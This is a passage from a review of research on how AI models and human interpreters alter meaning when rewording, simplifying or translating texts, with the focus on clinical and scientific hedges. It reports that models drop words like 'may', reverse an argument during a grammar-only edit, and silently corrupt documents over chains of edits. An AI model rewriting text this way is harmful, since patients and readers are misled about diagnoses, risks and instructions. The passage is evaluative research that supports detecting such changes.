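| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clinician | 50% | 38% | 46% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient | 48% | 43% | 38% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b, clinician | 53% | 38% | 44% | 56% |

On these figures, models without a warning keep the original certainty less than half the time, and they remove hedges far more often than they add them. Shifts towards more hedging made up about 2% or less of retained conditions. But the scoring probably makes the models look worse than they were.

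About a third of the marked pairs (3,233 of 9,184) are definite negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". A good plain-language version would be "you do not have pneumonia", but the researchers' list of negative phrases doesn't include "do not have". A program that relied on the list would find no recognised phrase beside "pneumonia", and could record a definite diagnosis for a patient whose letter rules it out.

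The same could happen to real hedges. The full list in the paper's appendix contains "may be", "may represent" and "may reflect", but not "may have", so "you may have pneumonia" could count as certain. However, a shorter table in the paper does include plain "may" as a cue. Some phrases appear at two levels. For example, "possible" is listed both for conditions that may be present and for conditions that someone still has to check.

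The researchers explain how they located each condition in the outputs but say less about how they recognised the wording around it, so the size of this problem is unclear. It would affect patient letters most, because their plain language differs most from the hospital phrases on the lists. Patient letters did score worse with every model, so some of that gap may be an artefact of the measurement. The published categories also don't account for 7% to 16% of retained conditions.

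With the cautionary prompt, the share of certainty kept rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. That comparison is sounder because both sides were scored the same way. But the prompt also asked models to stay close to the source's meaning and level of detail, which may have led them to reuse phrases that happened to be on the lists. Someone would have to read a sample of the "definite" cases to find out how many were actually definite.

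### Essays that change sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of those, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and the rest relied heavily on the model. GPT-4o then classified the essays. By its classification, heavy users were 69% more likely than people without a model to produce an essay that took neither side.

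This is weak evidence about rewording. Many heavy users had the model generate text from scratch, so there was no source text for it to distort. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs.

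The paper's comparison of human and AI revisions is more relevant because it used existing essays, which 86 students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised them using an expert's comments, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and changed the second claim to America not being ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The edited argument no longer makes sense, since benefits that outweigh the drawbacks are no reason to wait.

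The researchers report that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they don't count how many essays were affected. Their numerical evidence is limited to word counts and embeddings, and embeddings also reflect style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Those are large changes for minimal edits, but removing pronouns doesn't necessarily change an essay's position. The expert comments may also make the results harder to interpret, because some asked for better claims or evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to correct only the grammar.

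### Annotators who found most meanings intact

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result. They told gpt-oss-120b to reword claims from scientific papers without altering the facts. Four researchers compared 282 rewordings with the originals. In 82% of their judgements, the rewording kept the original meaning.

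Much of the difference from the studies above comes from the annotators' instructions, which were to mark a claim as changed only if some possible evidence would support one version and not the other. Under this rule, "approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better", but "arguably outperforms" means the same as "consistently outperforms", because the instructions treat that as a difference in tone. *From 'May' to 'Is'* would probably count that substitution as a downward shift.

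The 82% also covers very light edits. In half the conditions, the model inserted only one word, such as "notably" or "seemingly". The other half were full rewrites, meant either to impress reviewers or to sound more cautious.

| What the model did | Judgements | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted one decorative word | 100 | 90.0% |
| Inserted one cautious word | 97 | 84.5% |
| Rewrote in a cautious tone | 96 | 78.1% |
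| Rewrote to impress reviewers | 98 | 74.5% |

Annotators found a changed meaning in about 24% of their judgements across the two kinds of full rewrite. Before sampling the cautious rewrites, the researchers had removed the 26% that had a new hedge directly before a number or comparison. Annotators would probably have marked many of these as changed, since the guidelines gave "approximately" as an example of a change. They did not judge the grammar and fluency edits, so the study doesn't show whether asking an AI to fix grammar is safe.

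The annotators, who also co-authored the paper, disagreed about which claims had changed. One found a change in 5% of claims and another in 33%. Kappa was only 0.25, but it tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.71. If experts with written rules differ by a factor of nearly seven, the rate a single annotator finds depends as much on the annotator as on the model.

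Wu and colleagues mainly tested whether rewording affects other AI systems that check claims against tables and charts. Overall accuracy barely changed. But when rewording made a claim more cautious, all 11 checking models became more likely to accept it, even if the chart contradicted it. A vaguer claim is harder to refute, so weakening a claim can also mislead.

### Rewriting the rewriting

Text often passes through a model more than once. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had models paraphrase their own output five times. In scientific sentences, certainty changed mostly in the first round and then stabilized. In X-ray sentences, shifts toward greater certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly level. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers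 of uncertainty per hundred words, which may have given the models more to remove.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran much longer chains, in which small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, the story was that a bus had been fined. By the hundredth, it was that a small car had received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

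Translation through French, German and Dutch preserved facts much better than translation through Thai or Chinese. After ten rounds of translation, each passing through four other languages, the original text supported only about 5% of the facts in the output. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily.

Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly over repeated rewording when prompts were stricter or when the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, was low. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then stabilised. The study that found certainty shifts to be more common under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable wording, measured something different from accuracy, so both results could hold. Such a model may soon reach a version that it keeps reproducing, which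 preserves the facts but is more confident than the source. Nobody has tested this explanation, and lowering the temperature to avoid invented facts may not preserve the hedges.

People are more likely to ask a model for a long series of edits than to translate a text a hundred times. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated such a series with 19 models and real documents from 52 fields. They paired every instruction with another that reversed it. For instance, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference was damage. This table shows how similar the three best models' documents were to the originals.

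| Model | After 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a serious failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

Serious failures, which Laban and colleagues define as losses of ten points or more in a single pair of instructions, caused over 80% of the total loss for these three models. A user who checked the first few edits and found them clean would therefore have little assurance about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content (omission, in the interpreting studies' terms), while the best models mostly altered it (substitution). Substitution is harder to spot because nothing is missing.

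Laban and colleagues describe the result as an average loss of 25% of the content, but their score measures weighted similarity. For a recipe, ingredients and steps count for 40% each and tips for 20%, so a low score can mean wrong quantities rather than missing text. Many of the documents were also structured files such as accounts, subtitles and music notation, and the tasks involved heavy reorganisation. Someone who asks for twenty small changes to a letter would probably see less damage. GPT-5.4's final score also fell with length, from 91% for documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 60% for those of 10,000.

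### Speech translation against interpreters

Two 2026 studies compared AI speech translation with human interpreters and reached quite different results. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages that doctors had spoken in real appointments, including their hesitations. A researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate, while interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated every version back into English, and a clinician checked for medically important errors without knowing which versions came from Google Translate.

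| Languages | Google Translate, clinically wrong | Interpreters, clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 4 of 28 (14%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 24 of 56 (43%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

In one of the paper's examples of a clinically significant error, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient could easily conclude that the medicine was only for days without pain.

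The gap is large, but the figures are rough. There were only 14 passages, and each language's results reflect the particular interpreters who took part. They had completed four-week courses but held no national certification. Translating everything back into English can also add errors. The clinician reviewed only passages that other raters had already marked as wrong to some degree, yet the results table lists eight of Google's Burmese passages as clinically wrong and only four as linguistically wrong. The linguistic count may be lower because it leaves out passages that were only "partially wrong", but the researchers defined those errors as ones that did not fundamentally alter the clinical meaning.

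In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app that their own institution in Houston had built. Actors performed three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic in English and Spanish, and nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters from 1 to 5. The researchers decided beforehand to treat the app as no worse than an interpreter if it was clearly within 0.30 points. It met this standard for meaning (4.70 against the interpreters' 4.82) and terminology (4.75 against 4.81), but not for clarity (4.36 against 4.88) or fluency (3.72 against 4.86).

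The app kept the meaning fairly well but sounded bad, the opposite of the fluent but misleading text that language models tend to write. A listener may be more careful with a voice that sounds bad. But an average can hide a dangerous mistake. If the app had got one of the scripts' 33 lines completely wrong, scoring 1 instead of 5, its average would have dropped by 4 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.12 points. That equals the entire difference in the scores for meaning, and the app would still have passed.

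The two studies are compatible, since scripted Spanish is about the easiest material for a translation system and unscripted Burmese speech is among the hardest. Google's error rate was three times as high in the four less common languages as in Spanish and Vietnamese.

### How often people exaggerate

Press officers and journalists also strengthen scientific claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* cites earlier studies in which around 30% of findings were exaggerated as they passed through the media. In its own tests of news rewriting, the share strengthened ranged from 15% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By this comparison, some models exaggerate more than people do and others less, though the earlier studies used different definitions and articles.

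The researchers also had their judge model assess news sentences that people had written about the same findings. It found a shift in either direction in 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the first table. This is the better comparison because the same judge assessed both, but the tasks differed. A journalist works from the whole paper, and perhaps an interview, and can choose which finding to report, while the models had to rewrite the one sentence they were given. Nobody seems to have given human writers the same sentences and prompt, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

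### Possible causes

Models may shift certainty partly because they learned from text that leaves out hedges, but imitating a genre can't be the full explanation. Science journalism tends to drop hedges while radiology reports keep them, and models shifted certainty most when writing news and least on radiology. However, they also shifted it in plain paraphrases of scientific sentences, where no journalistic convention applied, and in news they shifted it more often than journalists had.

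Models may also drop words like "possibly" because of pressure to be brief and fluent. Du and colleagues favour this explanation because Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time when they asked it directly, but often failed to keep that level when rewriting. It seems to detect hedges but give them low priority. However, brevity alone doesn't explain the evidence well. Handover summaries, which had to be concise, kept certainty better than patient letters did, although the scoring may have exaggerated that gap. *From 'May' to 'Is'* also compared rewordings of matched length and found that differences in length did not fully explain the shifts.

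Another possible cause is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that models answering questions began to favour confident language after this stage, and that human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. This is good evidence about answers to questions, but a model rewording a source text might behave differently. The explanation also predicts stronger claims everywhere, whereas Llama 3.3 mostly weakened claims in radiology and GPT-5.4 mostly weakened them in news. Testing the same model on rewording before and after this stage would show how much the ratings contribute.

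The models' shifts in the strength of claims had almost no relation to the opinions they gave when asked (a correlation of about −0.1). This let the researchers largely rule out another explanation, that models strengthened the claims they believed and weakened the ones they doubted.

### Older models and newer ones

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in these studies. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also well out of date. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none of the studies covers the flagship models of late 2026.

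Newer models are likely to reduce some kinds of error more than others. In the long editing tasks, OpenAI's score rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 72% with GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues date these models 16 months apart, so their figures for damaged documents have probably become outdated quickly. Changes in certainty show no such clear trend. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted certainty less often than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in news but hardly less in radiology, and the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano in news. These comparisons mostly concern size rather than age, but they give little reason to assume that a more capable model will preserve words like "may".

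## Who can notice a change, and what helps them

Newer models still drop words like "may", so the people who use rewordings have to catch some changes themselves. Whether they can do so depends on which texts they have and what they know.

### Three grades of visibility

A coder can give each meaning change one of three grades:

1. **Visible alone.** The reader can notice the change from the rewording, using common sense and what they already know.
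2. **Visible by comparison.** The reader would have to check the rewording against the source text.
3. **Visible to a specialist.** Only someone with a skill that the reader lacks, such as a language or a profession, could notice.

The grade depends on the reader, so the coder has to specify who the reader is. In the invented discharge letter, the model wrote that the patient had not had this year's flu vaccine. If he had it last month, he will notice the mistake at once, but a nurse reading the same letter would need the original note to notice it.

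The patient would have trouble catching most of the other changes, even if the hospital gave him the original note. He wanted a simpler version because the note was hard to read, so he could compare "rule out pneumonia" with "pneumonia ruled out" and see no difference. A patient may therefore need a specialist to find a change that a doctor could find by comparing the two versions.

A clinician who has time to compare a simplified letter with the note they wrote can find almost any change. If a model translates the letter into Somali, the clinician usually can't check the translation.

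An author seems best placed to notice when a model's polishing has changed the meaning of her draft, because she has the draft and knows what she meant. But she may read her intended claim into a sentence that no longer states it. She may also notice a change and be satisfied anyway, as the heavy users of a model were in the essay experiment.

A later reader, such as a teacher marking an essay, never sees the draft and may not know that a model reworded it. This reader can catch only the changes that are noticeable from the reworded text alone. An evaluator should therefore grade how visible a change is to the person who will act on the text, even if somebody else could have checked it earlier.

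### Ratings from patients and clinicians

People who cannot check a rewording still form an opinion of it. Nápoles and colleagues asked patients and clinicians after each visit how well the interpreter had listened, explained things and helped them understand. Patients gave untrained interpreters and in-person professionals the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, although the untrained interpreters made errors about twice as often. Professionals on video averaged 4.3, although the same staff interpreted in person with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that patients may have liked the shorter wait for video.

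Clinicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the three types of interpreter. But when the researchers' own internists read the transcripts, they judged untrained interpreters worse than video professionals at conveying what clinicians had said. Unlike the people in the room, these internists knew both languages and had the whole conversation on paper.

With only five visits each for untrained and in-person interpreters, the identical averages could be a coincidence. The questions also covered things a patient can judge fairly, such as whether the interpreter listened, and an untrained interpreter, such as the patient's daughter, may listen very well. But the ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, and star ratings for AI summaries would be a poor guide for the same reason.

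### Interpreters' errors in AI-written notes

In a study published in July 2026, Rabotin and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Three medical students acted out five scripted visits in English and Spanish, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and the researchers played the recordings to both scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

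Omissions reached the notes most often, with the first scribe carrying over 6 of 9 and the second 7 of 9. Each scribe carried over 4 of 7 substitutions and 1 of 4 additions. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

Some omissions became false statements in the notes. In one script, the clinician asks about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asks only about the red blood, and the patient says no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools. In another script, the interpreter leaves out that the patient doesn't hear well, and one note reported "no other hearing problems". A doctor may ask about hearing if the note doesn't mention it, but a recorded denial gives no reason to ask.

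The researchers counted these denials as carried-over errors but accept that some could count as the scribe's inventions. Without them, the overall rates fall to 45% and 55%, and the rates for omissions to 44% and 67%. With 20 errors, each one moves a rate by five percentage points, so the two products differed by a single error in the main count. The researchers also used scripted recordings and software versions from August 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products in real clinics.

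An error that stays out of the note can still do harm. One script repeated the painkiller error from the Nápoles study, with the interpreter changing every 6 hours to every 4. Both notes gave 6 hours, which the scribe study counts as a success. But the patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and a doctor who checked the note would find the right one. One scribe also recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out, presumably because the scribe picked it up from the Spanish. A scribe that processes both languages could help catch interpreters' errors if it reported such differences instead of silently choosing one version.

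### What each aid can expose

Various aids make the comparison easier or do part of it for the reader. This table shows what each can reveal in principle. Researchers have tested only some of these aids on users.

| Aid | Changes it can expose | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript that both speakers check | Substitutions and omissions caused by misheard speech | Errors in translating or summarising a correct transcript |
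| Back-translation | Wrong terms, missing or garbled instructions | Errors that disappear on the way back |
| Quality estimate | Translations that are poor overall | A small but dangerous change in a good translation |
| Question-and-answer table | Omissions and substitutions in the facts it asks about | Additions, if the questions come from the source text |
| Side-by-side display | Any form, if the reader understands both texts | Whatever the reader skips |
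| Marked edits | Every word removed, added or replaced | Unmarked words whose meaning has shifted |
| List of changes by the model | Any form, if the model identifies the change | Changes the model fails to identify |
| Human review | Any form, including those that need a specialist | The reviewer's own oversights |

### Checking what the program heard

In early 2023, *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* tested Google Translate's conversation mode, which shows its transcript of each speaker's words. An interpreter played a parent and a clinician played the doctor, and they acted out the same consultation in five languages. When the transcript of their own words was wrong, they repeated the sentence up to twice.

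This check caught 22 of 26 misinterpretations in Spanish and 13 of 15 in French, but only 11 of 22 in Urdu, 4 of 9 in Arabic and 5 of 17 in Mandarin. Repetition corrected 19 of the 22 errors caught in Spanish, but only 4 of the 11 caught in Urdu.

The check failed when the program transcribed the words correctly and then mistranslated them. The French for "he's pretty congested" came out as "he is really pissed off". An Urdu-speaking parent mentioned two or three extra nappies, and the English version gave a number between one and 2,000. The study counts these errors as uncaught because the speaker's own transcript was correct, but a real doctor would surely have questioned a figure of 2,000. In Mandarin, the program sometimes confused 4 and 10, an error that neither side would be likely to notice.

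### Back-translation and quality estimates

A person who can't read a translation can have a machine translate it back and compare the result with the original. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 65 physicians who knew no Chinese did this or used a quality estimate, a program's rating of how well a translation keeps the meaning. They read 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. The researchers had chosen difficult sentences, so this share doesn't show Google's usual error rate.

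The main score rewarded confident correct decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. Physicians' average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. However, in a selection of the inadequate translations, back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors.

| Original sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct with back-translation | Correct with quality estimate |
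|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates misled some physicians. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, the program labelled two as consistent with the original. Back-translation can instead make a good translation look bad, because the second translation can add errors. Mehandru and colleagues found that quality estimates worked better for adequate translations and back-translation worked better for inadequate ones, and they suggest combining the two.

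Neither aid helped much with the warning about ibuprofen. A back-translation can hide an error by restoring the original wording, and that may have happened here. It could easily have happened with Willie Ramirez too, because translating "intoxicated" back into Spanish would probably give *intoxicado*, the word his family had used.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids. In the experiment, 73 English speakers with little Spanish judged whether 20 translated sentences of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half were safe, and half contained errors that needed a bilingual reviewer. Each participant decided first without help and then with one of the aids. One aid, a question-and-answer table, showed answers to the same questions from the original and from a back-translation, so that readers could look for mismatches.

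| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

Every aid except highlighting significantly improved decisions. The highlights were on the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. Question-and-answer tables did best, though not significantly better than back-translation. Their lead over highlighting is partly due to chance differences between the groups given each aid. On a score that also counts confidence, the gap between these two groups was 0.25 after they saw the aids, but it was already 0.13 before.

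Participants found the model's explanations as helpful as the tables, even though the explanations more often led them to abandon correct decisions. Even with the best aid, participants got almost a quarter of decisions wrong. Most groups were worse at spotting bad translations than at confirming good ones.

### Comparing two texts in one language

When someone asks a model to simplify or polish an English text, the reader can compare the two versions directly because both are in English. A side-by-side display makes this easier, but the reader still has to check one against the other. Even experts who do this may disagree, as the annotators of reworded scientific claims did.

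Marked edits, like tracked changes in a word processor, show the reader where to look. They work well for light corrections, where a deleted "perhaps" stands out. In a full rewrite, nearly every word is marked, so the same deletion is easy to miss among hundreds of others. A sentence can also change meaning without being marked. Suppose a leaflet reads, "Use the cream on the rash. If it spreads, switch to the ointment. Apply it twice a day." If a model cuts the second sentence, the cut is marked but the third sentence isn't, although "it" now means the cream instead of the ointment.

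A model can also list its changes and explain each one. The physicians in the Chinese study asked for something similar, with the location and medical category of each error. But a model that fails to recognise a lost hedge may also leave it off the list, and the list could persuade the reader that nothing else has changed. None of these studies tested such lists. The closest evidence comes from Ki and colleagues, who found that model-written explanations helped on average but misled more people than the other aids did. Judge models can also miss changes in meaning. A safer design would use ordinary software to find every difference in wording and the model only to sort the differences by likely importance, with the full set still available.

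### Human review

US law requires human review of some machine translations. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes, a rule covers organisations that serve people with limited English. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of that rule, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

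- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions. But the requirement applies only to translation, so it does not cover a model that simplifies an English letter for an English-speaking patient, even though the simplified letter could omit the same instruction.

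A translator has the skill that the patient and clinician lack, so a translator's review can in principle expose any form of change. The review works only if the translator starts from the source text instead of just correcting clumsy phrases in the translation. The rule's paragraph on machine translation does not specify how to do the review.

Professional translation can also take too long. Martos and colleagues report that translations can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly take several days, which is too late for a family leaving hospital that afternoon. Reviewing a machine draft may be quicker. The Seattle study found that professionals also make mistakes, but its translators worked without a machine draft, so their error rates do not show how many machine errors a reviewer would catch.

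### The interpreter's duty to speak up

All these aids leave someone else to find the intermediary's mistakes, but professional interpreters have a duty to report their own. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), tells interpreters to correct an error as soon as possible. An interpreter who doesn't know a technical term should ask what it means before going on, and tell everyone present that the question is the interpreter's own.

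An interpreter in the Nápoles study told a patient in Spanish to take two teaspoons of cough medicine twice a day, then turned to the clinician and asked, "Two teaspoons two times? Four times a day?" The researchers coded such questions as part of accurate interpretation.

NCIHC is revising its standards, and its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* was still a draft in July 2026, after the council had collected comments. Under the accompanying *Prompts and Examples*, interpreters should judge when and how to correct an error that affects the meaning, and could begin with "The interpreter made a mistake." Interpreters who don't know a patient's regional variety of the language, and have no better-qualified colleague available, should warn everyone that they may need to ask more questions. A Bolivian doctor following that advice might have asked a Cuban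 family what they meant by *intoxicado*.

He might also have seen no reason to ask, since he knew a familiar meaning of the word. The duty exposes only the errors and doubts that the intermediary notices. Still, a model could follow the same rule with little effort. It could respond to "n3" in a psychiatric note by leaving a visible question for the clinician instead of writing "three times a day". If later information showed that an earlier version was wrong, the model should point out the correction, because a patient who has already printed the first letter will not benefit from an unannounced correction in the second.

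### Combining severity, frequency and visibility

Engineers have a standard way to decide which possible faults to deal with first. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process can fail and the effects of each failure. It then scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability, with 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect. Many teams multiply the three scores:

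risk priority number = severity × frequency × detectability.

Listing possible failures is useful because it makes a team think about who would catch each one before it does harm. But ranking them by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can mislead. Suppose a model very occasionally drops "not" from a dosing instruction, which scores 10 × 1 × 8 = 80, and often makes friendly messages sound slightly stiff, which scores 2 × 9 × 5 = 90. The team would deal with the stiff messages first.

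These scores are only ranks, like the severity grades that mislead when averaged. If the team had labelled its top grade 100 instead of 10, the grades would keep the same order but the dosing error would score 800. A team could also lower a score by adding a "compare with original" button and assuming that it makes errors easier to detect, even if nobody uses it.

Measured rates, however, can be multiplied. If 10 in 10,000 letters contain a certain error and 80% of patients miss it in tests, about 8 in 10,000 letters will mislead a patient. A team can calculate this figure separately for each grade of severity and start with the life-threatening changes, however rare they are. It would have to test readers, as the two translation experiments did, to find out how many miss each kind of change, because the three visibility grades show only what a reader would need to notice a change.

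## Automatic checks of meaning and where they fail

Testing readers takes too long for a hospital to do it for every letter it sends, so developers also use programs that compare a rewording with its source text and return a score or a verdict. The following sentence from an invented medicine leaflet, with two rewordings, shows how the main kinds of check differ.

- **Source text:** "Taking this medicine with alcohol may cause severe drowsiness in older patients."
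- **Changed version:** "Taking this medicine with alcohol causes severe drowsiness in older patients."
- **Faithful version:** "Older people who drink while on this drug might become very sleepy."

The changed version presents a risk as a certainty. A good check would reject it and accept the faithful one.

### Word overlap

The simplest check, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The source and the changed version share 10 of 13 words, a score of about 0.77. The source and the faithful version share only "this" and "older", 2 of 22 words, a score of about 0.09. The check therefore wrongly ranks the changed version above the faithful one.

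Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared runs of words, have the same weakness. They can reveal that a model cut half the text of a letter, but their scores barely change when it drops a "not" or adds a zero to a dose.

### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

Embeddings reduce the penalty for using different words, because texts about similar things get similar lists of numbers. A program compares two embeddings, *u* and *v*, by the angle between them:

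cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

A result of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. "Drink" and "alcohol" appear in similar contexts, so the faithful version would score much better than it did on word overlap. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared "Global warming is real" with other sentences using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78.

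Truong and colleagues then retrained the model on sentences with added negations and hedges, which changed the two scores to 0.39 and 0.85. But the training treated a hedged sentence as a match for the plain one, because it mainly aimed to separate both from the negated one. That teaches the model to place "may cause" close to "causes", so it could be even worse at finding lost hedges.

BERTScore gives every word an embedding that depends on the words around it, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) explains that this makes it more tolerant of faithful paraphrases than word counts are. Precision (*P*) is the average match score for the words of the rewording, recall (*R*) is the average for the words of the source, and the final score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). In the changed version, every source word except "may" has an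 almost perfect match. If the best match for "may" scored 0.5, recall would fall by only about 0.04 (0.5 ÷ 12).

Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore for the hospital summaries and patient letters in which models had often dropped hedges. They describe the scores as around 82% in all test setups, though their table shows a range from 82.0% to 86.5%. In the same setups, the models kept the original certainty for only 34% to 63% of the medical conditions they still named.

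However, the two measures rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 calculated from the published figures for the 12 combinations of model, task and prompt. One likely reason is that both tend to give higher scores to outputs that reuse the source's phrases. BERTScore might therefore help a team choose between two prompts, but a score of 84% is almost no help in telling whether a particular letter lost a "possibly".

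Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, separated wording from meaning by making 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Most of the edits reversed or sharply altered the law, for instance by changing *doit* (must) to *peut* (may), but left about 93% of the word overlap intact. For each measure *m*, Baral calculated

margin = (*m*(identical) − *m*(edited)) / (*m*(identical) − *m*(unrelated)).

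A margin of 0% means that the edited sentence scores the same as an exact copy, and 100% means that it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. Word overlap had a margin of 8%, and seven versions of embedding similarity and BERTScore had margins of 2% to 4%. All seven scored the exact copy slightly higher than the edited sentence every time, but the difference was too small to be useful for checking real rewordings, where any change of wording also lowers the score.

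The 13 measures that Baral tested detected some edits less well than others. On average, removing a negation produced a margin of 33% and multiplying an amount by ten produced 26%. Swapping "insurer" and "insured" produced only 3.5%, although it changes who has to pay.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Developers train entailment models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. A two-way check asks such a model two questions:

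1. Does the source entail the rewording? If not, the rewording has added or strengthened something.
2. Does the rewording entail the source? If not, the rewording has left out or weakened something.

A rewrite that changes "may cause" to "causes" should fail only the first test, because "causes" entails "may cause" but not the reverse. This is easy to get wrong when designing a check, because dropping "may" is an omission in form, but the rewrite would pass the second test, which normally finds omissions.

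The two-way check did best in Baral's comparison, with a margin of 67%, compared with 42% to 47% for either direction alone. But the entailment model also scored identical sentences too low, giving an average probability of 0.78 that a sentence entailed itself. Only 1.3% of identical pairs scored above 0.99, so a strict threshold would reject unchanged texts.

Baral tested no faithful paraphrases, so the study can't show how often the check would reject them. The training data for entailment models also contains many contrasts such as "all" and "some", so the models may react to the familiar pattern and not to how it changes the law. Baral acknowledges both limitations.

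### Summary metrics and harmless edits

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so it nearly always fails the second entailment test. Metrics for summaries therefore usually check only whether the source supports the summary's content. They can't detect an omission unless it makes a remaining sentence false or unsupported.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested whether six factual consistency metrics stay stable when only the wording changes. They had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways meant to keep the facts. The table shows average scores for the legal summaries after four of these edits. The metrics use different scales, so scores are best compared along each row.

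| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
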